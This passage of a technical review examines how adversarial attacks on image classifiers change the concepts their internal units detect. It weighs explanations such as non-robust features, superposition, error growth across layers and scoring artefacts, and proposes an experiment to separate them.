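Since the deep layers changed most, Mikriukov and colleagues searched them for concepts. They arranged a layer's activations in a table $A$, with a row for every position in every image and a column for every unit, and looked for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$. A small example has four positions and three units:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&1&3\\4&3&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

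Each row of the last table gives a concept as a direction over the three units. The table before it shows how much of each concept is present at each position. For instance, the fourth position contains the first concept with weight 2 and the second with weight 1. The middle unit belongs to both concepts, so it would look mixed if scored alone.

The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers, so concepts can only add activation. The method needs no labels. A person then tries to name each concept by looking at the images in which it is strongest, but this is not always possible.

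They ran the factorization separately on clean and attacked images, so they had to match the two sets of concepts. For each concept, they mapped where it occurs in the images, and they compared these maps by IoU. They chose the pairing with the highest total IoU and counted a concept as changed if the IoU of its pair was below a cut-off. They tried cut-offs of 75%, 50% and 25%. Unlike the IoU in network dissection, this one involves no human labels.

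In all five networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the fewest concepts, while BIM and PGD changed similar, larger numbers. The researchers also examined images of fire trucks attacked so that ResNet-18 would classify them as taxis. A windshield concept appeared before and after the attacks but highlighted partly different areas. BIM also produced a concept that the researchers could not interpret and that had no close counterpart on clean images. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, every concept kept a counterpart, but the concepts' importance to the prediction changed, with a correlation of 0.76 between their importance before and after the attack.

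Some of these changes may come from refitting the concepts. Even without an attack, a factorization might separate windshields from cabins in one set of images and merge them in another. Repeating it on noisy copies of the clean images would show how often this happens, but the researchers don't report such a test. They could also have kept the directions from the clean images and measured how much of each remained after the attack, similar to keeping a unit's clean threshold. Even if a concept really changed, we couldn't tell from that which units changed, which is also true of the 2017 layer distances.

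### A few directions, set mostly by the target

Mikriukov and colleagues also analyzed the effect of the perturbation, which is the difference between a layer's activations on the attacked image and on the clean one. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on, until there are as many components as units in the layer. The table gives the percentage of components needed to cover 50% and 90% of the variance. The results for PGD are within 0.2 percentage points of those for BIM.

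| Network | Units in the layer | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 8.5 / 53.1 | 6.5 / 47.4 | 0.4 / 19.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 8.9 / 53.2 | 9.4 / 53.9 | 0.9 / 25.8 |
| MobileNet | 960 | 3.7 / 35.6 | 2.3 / 26.5 | 0.7 / 17.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.5 / 58.3 | 10.4 / 52.8 | 1.1 / 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2.6 / 23.8 | 1.3 / 12.1 | 0.3 / 7.6 |

Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components account for half the variance, whereas an effect spread evenly over all directions would require half of them. Under BIM, the number of components needed is similar across networks, at about 36 to 59, and the percentages are lowest in MobileNet and ResNet-50 largely because their layers have more units. The paper gives no such figures for random noise or for the differences between ordinary photographs, which may be similarly concentrated. An effect concentrated in a few directions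 can still involve many units, because a single component can combine all 512 units of a layer.

To test whether single directions can reproduce an attack, the researchers started from the clean activations $\tilde{x}$ and moved them gradually along one direction $m$, a vector of length 1. They then let the rest of the network, $g$, compute the class probabilities:

$$g\left(\tilde{x} + \gamma\,(\tilde{\delta} \cdot m)\,m\right)$$

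Here $\tilde{\delta}$ is the full effect of the perturbation, the product $\tilde{\delta} \cdot m$ is the amount of it that lies along $m$, and $\gamma$ rises from 0. Of the three NMF directions tried for each attack, one or two usually raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the original class, although more slowly than the full perturbation did. The third often strengthened the original class.

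NMF can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers discarded all decreases in activation before looking for these directions. The directions they found from increases alone were enough to imitate an attack, which fits the evidence from single units that promotion matters more than suppression.

The directions depended mostly on the target class. For attacks on ResNet-50 that aimed at "taxi", the researchers took three directions from each combination of seven original classes and three attacks, then compared all 63. They found two large groups of about 20 similar directions each, and both groups included directions from vehicle, animal and fruit classes. A group would have 21 directions if each of the 21 combinations contributed one, so two of the three directions may be common to nearly all attacks aimed at "taxi".

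Some of this was inevitable, as in the 2017 distance measurements. The ResNet-50 layer is the last one before the class scores, so every attack aimed at "taxi" must work through the same fixed weights. This explanation is weaker for VGG-11 and ResNet-18, where more layers follow the tested one, but the researchers report at least one large group for the other networks and targets too.

Shared directions could explain the false firing in the 2017 experiment if taxi units have large weights in the taxi direction. But the paper doesn't list the units with the largest weights, so those units may equally have no clear concept. Apart from the patches, the analysis also covers only targeted attacks that use the network's own weights. An untargeted attack might follow different directions.

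### Named concepts, layer by layer

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the naming problem by choosing the concepts in advance. It adds a component to a sparse autoencoder that learns to predict, from a layer's activations, whether each concept is present and where. A vision-language model and a segmentation model provide the labels. This gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 in each layer.

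They applied this method to two ResNet-18s, one that classifies the gender of faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and one trained on ImageNet. They compared the scores for clean and FGSM images using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. For a single yes-or-no concept, a shift in probability from 0.50 to 0.63 gives a distance of about 0.1.

| Layer of ResNet-18 | CelebA | ImageNet |
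|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.080 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 0.095 | 0.036 |
| 14 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| 17 | 0.109 | 0.047 |

The disturbance again grows with depth, by 65% on faces and 57% on ImageNet. This may not hold outside convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, the distance on faces peaked at 0.225 in layer 4 and fell to 0.119 in the last layer. On ImageNet, it fell from 0.070 in the first layer to 0.048 in the last.

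Ding and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of the concept scores by their entropy, which is highest for scores near 0.5. In the last ResNet-18 layer tested on faces, average entropy was 0.253 overall, 0.289 for images that the network misclassified without an attack, and 0.304 for adversarial images. Much of the added uncertainty therefore seems to accompany errors of any kind. Complete reversals don't change the entropy, since a score of 0.1 has the same entropy as a score of 0.9.

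A simple threshold on entropy in layer 9 reportedly separates adversarial from clean ImageNet images well, ranking the adversarial image higher in 87% of pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the layer's nearly identical averages, 0.186 and 0.185.

The researchers then retrained one layer at a time on clean and adversarial images. In the ResNet-18 for faces, retraining layer 17, where the attack had disturbed the concept scores most, raised accuracy on adversarial images the most, from 40% to 68%. They take this as evidence that the distances identify the most vulnerable layers. But the distance in layer 17 barely changed, from 0.109 to 0.106. Retraining layer 5 nearly halved its distance, from 0.066 to 0.035, but raised accuracy only to 55%. If the scores are still valid after retraining, this suggests that a network can classify many more attacked images correctly while its concept scores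 remain about as disturbed as before.

A score for a combination also depends on how one finds the combination. A common method is to find the direction that best separates images with a concept from images without it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that this direction can depend strongly on the largely arbitrary choice of images without the concept. If these were all indoor scenes, for example, a direction for birds might partly measure sky. Unit labels have a similar weakness because they depend on the probing images.

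*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures concepts with a separate vision-language model instead of the network under attack. When FGSM with a bound of 16 made the attacked network classify CIFAR-10 airplanes as birds, the vision-language model's scores for "body" and "sky" shifted more than its score for "airplane". These shifts don't measure changes in the attacked network's units, but they show that a perturbation made for one network can change what another detects. This supports taking the reference masks for dissection from clean images.

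### Changing the class and the concepts separately

Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed attacks that control both the predicted class and the detected concepts, and tested the idea with two co-authors in an expanded paper in 2026. They trained readouts for shapes, colors and symbols on inner layers of five networks, including VGG-16. They trained the traffic-sign readouts on synthetic images that combine these properties freely, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, so that a readout for octagons could not just rely on the word "STOP".

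The researchers used rules such as "a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal and red and has the stop symbol". One attack tried to make the network's predictions and concept readouts break these rules, and another tried to make them follow the rules more closely. In VGG-16, each attack caused errors on at least 99.9% of traffic signs. Across the networks, the first attack lowered the average agreement with the rules and the second raised it. Misclassification therefore doesn't require one particular change in the concept readouts.

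The perturbation bound was 0.3, or about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is far larger than in the other experiments and makes the changes clearly visible. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the readouts still recognized the sign, because a rule counts as satisfied even when the network detects neither the sign nor any of its properties.

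## Competing explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have at least five explanations for how adversarial attacks affect units. The units may never have detected objects. They may work as before but respond to patterns that people cannot see, or they may mix several features that interfere with each other. Small errors may grow from layer to layer. Some of the measured change may come from how concept alignment is scored. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some results that seem to favor one would occur under all of them.

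### Lost detectors and driven detectors

In the 2019 count, concept detectors seem to disappear under attack, whereas in the 2017 and 2020 experiments, attacks activate the detectors for the target class. Much of this contradiction arises because the studies compare the same behavior with different references.

Suppose we test a bed unit on 50 photographs of bedrooms and 50 of ski slopes, counting whole images instead of pixels. On the clean images, the unit fires for 40 bedrooms and no ski slopes, so its IoU with beds is 40/50 = 0.8. An attack then makes the network classify every bedroom as a ski slope and vice versa, and the unit now fires for 5 bedrooms and 35 ski slopes. Its IoU with the images that show beds is 5/85 = 0.06, but its IoU with the images that the network classifies as bedrooms is 35/55 = 0.64. By the first measure, which network dissection uses, the unit is no longer a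 bed detector. By the second, which the 2017 comparison with target classes uses, the unit still agrees fairly well with the network's classification.

The choice of reference doesn't explain everything. VGG-16 also lost most of its texture detectors in 2019, and few ImageNet classes are textures, so it is less obvious what those units could have followed instead. The choice of reference also doesn't favor one explanation over the others, because units would follow the predicted class whether they detect class patches, respond to invisible patterns or are affected by interference.

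### What any successful attack must change

Because a ResNet's class scores are weighted sums of the average activations $a_k$ of the last layer's units, one can calculate how much an attack has to change them. Suppose the original class $s$ leads the target class $t$ by a score of $m$. The attack succeeds only if it changes the averages by amounts $\Delta a_k$ that overcome this lead:

$$\sum_k (w_{t,k} - w_{s,k})\,\Delta a_k > m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta a\|_2 > \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_s\|_2}$$

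For example, if the lead is 5 and the two classes' weights differ by 0.1, up or down, for each of 512 units, the attack only has to change each unit's average by about 0.1 in the right direction. If it changed only 20 units, it would have to change each by 2.5. When typical averages are around 1, a unit's average could rise by that much but not fall by it, because it cannot go below zero. This limit may be one reason attacks seem to rely more on promoting the target than on suppressing the original class.

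Bau and colleagues selected units on which the two answers depend, and the attack had to change the answer, so the finding that it changes those units is nearly circular. Some loss of concept alignment is also expected in these units, because an attack that makes the network classify a ski slope as a bedroom has to create evidence for a bedroom in an image with no beds. The loss could still be too small to affect IoU, for example if every unit's activation changes by a tenth but none crosses its threshold.

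The same argument applies to earlier layers, because later layers receive the image only through them. But the necessary change in earlier layers may be tiny if later layers magnify it. It is still unclear how far the loss of alignment exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whether it spreads to units that matter little to either class, and whether it also occurs in early layers.

Stevinson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when studying how attacks affect class scores. They compared the changes in scores with a prediction from the network's weights, but excluded the original and target classes because the attack fixes the direction of those changes in advance. A study of units could likewise exclude those with large weights for either class.

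### Did the units ever detect objects?

Dong and colleagues (2017) considered two hypotheses for why networks misclassify attacked images. The first is that the units still match the objects in the image, but their responses don't distinguish the classes well enough. The second is that the units no longer match the objects. Their results favored the second. They went further and concluded that the units had only ever responded to patches that help to predict a class.

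The best argument for this view is that training rewards a classifier only for predicting the correct label, such as "bulbul", and not for finding a bird's head. If part of a feeder predicted the label equally well, a unit might respond to that instead. The view predicts that when the evidence for a class doesn't coincide with the object, a unit responds to the evidence. The false firing in the 2017 experiment fits this prediction, as does the AlexNet unit that helps to recognize animals by their fur.

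But a unit that fails under attack may still detect objects, unless detection is defined strictly. A smoke alarm that steam can set off still detects smoke. If a detector has to withstand every change that people cannot see, then the ordinary networks in these experiments don't recognize birds either, and the failure is not specific to their units.

The explanation is also incomplete. An attacked picture of a van contains no visible patch of a bird, so a unit that responds to such patches should not fire. It fires anyway, so the "patch" can be something invisible, which is the main idea of the next explanation.

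Evidence from clean images also counts against this explanation. The scene classifier of Bau and colleagues has no airplane class, and pictures from its five aviation classes (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway) don't always contain airplanes. Yet its airplane unit detects the airplanes themselves, even in photographs from another collection. The units that match concepts best are also important to many classes, whereas a patch useful for a single class should matter only to that class.

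The same paper dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens and was trained without class labels. Some of its units match ovens, chairs and windows. In a similar network for pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. This evidence is indirect, because a generator's units help to produce objects instead of detecting them, but units can evidently come to match objects without being trained to predict classes.

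### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice. A network trained for accuracy will use them, and an attack can rewrite them without visibly changing the picture.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation:

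$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the correct class, but a small adversarial perturbation can reverse its association with that class. For example, a faint stripe pattern might be slightly stronger in pictures of dogs than in pictures of cats, but a small perturbation could reverse that difference.

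To show that such features exist, the researchers adversarially perturbed every training image toward a target class and relabeled it as that class. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabeled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did this in two versions, one with random target classes and one with a fixed target for each original class.

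| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network's 43.7% score in the last row is the most surprising result. If all the dogs are labeled "cat", a network that learns from what people see will call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network must therefore have learned something about real cats from the perturbations alone.

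On this account, a bird unit may compute the same function under attack. Suppose its activation on a clean bird is 10, of which 6 comes from the visible shape and 4 from a faint pattern that real birds also have. An attack can shift the pattern's contribution by 8 in either direction. An attacked bird then gives 6 + 4 − 8 = 2, and an attacked van gives 0 + 8 = 8. The unit still adds up shape and pattern, but the pattern no longer matches the object people see. The label "bird" was accurate for ordinary photographs but omitted the unit's response to the pattern.

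On this account, the response to real birds should weaken under attack but survive to the extent that the unit relies on shape. Adversarial training should help, because it makes the network rely less on the faint pattern. Both predictions fit the experiments loosely. A more specific prediction is that the same attacked van should also excite bird units in other networks, because the pattern is in the photographs rather than in one network's weights. The relabeling experiment suggests another test: dissecting the networks trained on apparently mislabeled images. If the explanation is right, some of their units should match birds in ordinary photographs.

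Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out other causes. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random targets could come from robust features that leak into the perturbed images. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that mislead only one network, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) use the term "adversarial bugs" for images like Nakkiran's and ask how common they are. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and checked how much an attacked image changed the copies' average prediction. A large change suggests that the attack used a pattern in the data, and almost no change suggests a bug in the original network's weights. In ResNets trained on small photographs, many successful attacks with small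 perturbations were bugs. Stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data.

The two kinds of adversarial images also respond differently to small changes. After random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes, ordinary PGD images kept their target label 95% of the time, while about 86% of the images made to mislead only one network went back to the correct label.

If this also holds for larger photographs, the experiments on units may have mixed two phenomena. Dong and colleagues' images had to mislead three networks in the same way, which favors patterns the networks share. The Carlini-Wagner attack on the ski resort image was designed to find the smallest perturbation that misled one network, which makes bugs more likely. A bed unit that fires because of a bug isn't responding to anything in real bedrooms, so the argument that it keeps its function would not apply.

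### Features that share units

A layer with 512 units can represent more than 512 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. This interference is small as long as few features are present at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe how an attacker can use it. Let the reading for "bed" be

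$$r_{\text{bed}} = x_{\text{bed}} + \sum_{j} \epsilon_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the strength of another feature and $\epsilon_j$ is its overlap with the bed direction. Suppose there are 400 other features, each with an overlap of 0.1, which is typical of random directions in a layer of 100 units. An attacker who can make a total change of size 1 (the square root of the summed squares) could spend it all on $x_{\text{bed}}$ and raise the reading by 1. Changing each of the other 400 features by just 0.05 costs the same and raises the reading by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, although nothing about beds has changed.

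*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that a small model's vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much of this carries over to real networks, since there are good explanations of adversarial images that don't involve superposition.

Superposition predicts that an attack from "ski resort" to "bedroom" should also disturb units unrelated to either class, in a pattern that follows from the overlaps between features. Widening the layer should reduce this disturbance. The invisible-pattern explanation alone does not predict that reduction, because the patterns would be in the photographs however wide the layer is.

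A unit can respond to several concepts without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that units also look mixed when features don't overlap but aren't aligned with individual units. For instance, two features at right angles to each other can each use the same two units equally. Both units would then respond to both features, but separate readouts could still recover each feature without interference.

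The most direct evidence comes from Stevinson and colleagues, who trained small networks with a layer narrower than the number of classes and calculated the best possible attack from the weights. Real attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial images. When they kept one class at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

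They then tested vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with a layer of two units. With ten units, one for each class, it dropped to 0.16. An ImageNet ResNet-18, one of the networks that Dong and colleagues dissected, has 1,000 classes and only 512 units in its last hidden layer, so some overlap is unavoidable. But these tests used class directions at the end of a network, so they don't show that interference makes a bed unit fire on snow.

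Shi and colleagues add that the formula for the best attack holds for any linear classifier, with or without overlapping features. Its success alone is therefore not evidence for superposition. The experiments that changed the layer's width are more informative, although they also changed the network's capacity.

Adversarial training offers another test, since it should reduce superposition if superposition causes the vulnerability. The results conflict. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that adversarial training roughly halved interference in small models. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which the paper takes as a sign of less superposition. But robust activations could be easier to reconstruct for another reason, such as being smoother.

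Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features differently. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The effective number of features, $F$, is 4 when four features are equally active, but only 1.2 when one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each. Adversarial training raised $F$ on easy tasks or in wide networks and lowered it on hard tasks or in narrow networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, $F$ fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Greater robustness therefore doesn't require fewer features per unit, at least by this measure, which depends on how well the autoencoder describes the layer.

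Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. The mechanism is plausible for single units in convolutional networks, but there is little direct evidence for it.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A perturbation that barely affects the first layer can become large if every layer magnifies it slightly. If it grows by 30% per layer, a relative change of 1% becomes about 4% after the 5 convolutional layers of AlexNet and 30% after the 13 of VGG-16. Concept alignment would then degrade most in object detectors, which are mostly in the last layers, and least in the color and texture detectors in early layers.

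The depth measurements in convolutional networks and the better survival of texture detectors support this explanation. The evidence from AlexNet is mixed, because AlexNet kept more of its object detectors than the deeper networks in 2019 but not in 2022.

The growth of errors across layers can't by itself explain which units rise and which fall. If layers magnified all errors equally, snow units and bed units would be equally likely to rise or fall, and random noise would mislead the network about as easily as an attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that only very strong random noise misleads most networks. The layers must therefore magnify errors in some directions far more than in others, and the attack perturbs the input in those directions.

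These directions could be special because of interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that an attack exploits overlaps in one layer to produce false activations, then uses those activations to do the same in the next layer. Invisible patterns could also grow from layer to layer if each layer collects weak evidence from a larger part of the image. Growth with depth is compatible with both accounts, so it cannot distinguish between them.

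If errors spread as they grow, units with little weight for either class should lose alignment too, even though changing them does little for the attack. Bau and colleagues found the largest changes in the important units, which suggests that the spread is limited, but the largest changes alone don't show how much alignment the other units lost.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Detection thresholds, near-ties between concepts and altered image statistics can all make a unit seem to lose its concept. A small drop in IoU can push a weak detector below the threshold, and random noise changes the concept labels of some units even without an attack.

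Recomputing the threshold can have a larger effect than these. Suppose a bed unit fires on 500 of 100,000 pixels. Of these, 300 lie on beds, which cover 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. An attack leaves the unit's responses to these pixels unchanged but makes it respond even more strongly to 500 others, in pictures without beds. With the clean threshold, the IoU falls to 300/1,700 = 0.18. With a recomputed threshold, the unit may fire only on the 500 strongest pixels, none of which lie on a bed. Its IoU is then 0, although its response to beds hasn't changed.

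This crowding out could explain how attacks that change a few units per image can remove most detectors from a count. If the target class varies between images, each unit may be a target of only a few attacks. But if attacks strongly activate a unit across half the area of 1% of the images, those pixels fill its quota of 0.5%. Almost every detector could therefore lose its label, even if attacks target each one in only a small share of images. Whether this happened in 2019 depends on how the targets varied and on the threshold, which the paper doesn't specify.

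Scoring cannot account for all of the change. The ski-resort attack also changed the units' peak activations, which don't depend on a threshold, label or cut-off. The 2017 distances between whole layers don't depend on them either. But the scoring method could still make the published counts overstate the loss considerably.

### Which explanations can hold together

Growth with depth and scoring effects are compatible with each other and with all the other explanations. Under both of the first two explanations, bird units respond to whatever helps to predict birds. The disagreement is mainly over whether to call this a failure to detect birds or correct behavior. The two differ in substance only if units also follow class evidence instead of objects in ordinary photographs.

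Invisible patterns and interference can also occur together, since a faint pattern may be fragile because its direction overlaps with that of a class. Stevinson and colleagues propose that the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps its direction separate from those that affect the decision. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* also offers an explanation of the relabeling experiment, in which attacks activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

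Attacks that work on several networks are therefore consistent with both explanations. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to shared patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to feature overlaps that the networks share. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, the percentage of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features. Crawford's method counts both cases as patterns in the data because it only measures whether other copies of the network also change their predictions.

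| Explanation | What it predicts for a bed unit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Class patches | Follows evidence for bedrooms, even on clean images | Responds to beds where they say nothing about the class |
| Invisible patterns | False firing on the same attacked images in other networks | False firing in one network only |
| Interference | Changes even when neither class involves beds | Side effects equally large in a wider network |
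| Growth with depth | More loss in later layers, including in unimportant units | Loss only in units important to the two classes |
| Scoring | Large loss of IoU with little change in activation | Large changes in activation on the same pixels |

### An experiment that would separate them

A useful experiment would measure all these predictions on the same units. It could use a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of places, since scene classifiers have many object detectors but few object classes:

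1. Train the network from five random starts, at its normal width and at double width. Label the units on half of a collection with human-drawn masks and keep the other half for testing.
2. Prepare several versions of each test photograph: the clean image, one with random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and targeted PGD images at several bounds. Show each network the images made for it and those made for the other starts.
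3. Keep each unit's clean label. Record its average activation on pixels with the concept, its firing on images without the concept, and its IoU with both the clean and the recomputed threshold.
4. For each attack, separate the units with large weights for the original or target class from those with weights near zero for both. Repeat the measurements in early layers, using the effect of removing a unit as the measure of importance.
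5. Add clean photographs in which objects and scenes come apart, such as beds in a warehouse and bedrooms from which someone has removed the bed.

The last set of images tests the first explanation, that the units never detected objects, without any attack. If bed units fire in bedrooms without beds but not for beds in warehouses, they detect bedrooms. If they fire only when a bed is present, in either setting, the first explanation is wrong for these units, however badly they do under attack.

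Comparing networks trained from different random initializations would show whether false firing depends on one set of weights. If it also occurs in the other networks, comparing networks of different widths becomes important. A decrease in false firing in a wider network with about the same accuracy would favor interference as the explanation, while no decrease would favor patterns in the photographs. The second result would be weaker evidence, because a wider network may learn more features and still have just as many features per neuron.

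One way to deal with the circularity is to calculate the smallest change in the last layer's activations that flips the prediction, whether or not any image could produce it. Scoring the units after this change would give a baseline for the loss of concept alignment that comes with the wrong answer. Any further loss under a real attack would need another explanation, especially if it also appeared in unimportant units and early layers.

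A second attack could test whether changing the network's prediction requires a loss of concept alignment. It would search for an image that changes the prediction while keeping the activation maps of all concept detectors as close as possible to their values on the clean image. If it succeeded with nearly the same perturbation bound as an ordinary attack, the loss of alignment under ordinary attacks would be mostly a side effect. If it needed a much larger bound, changing the detectors would be an important part of how attacks work.
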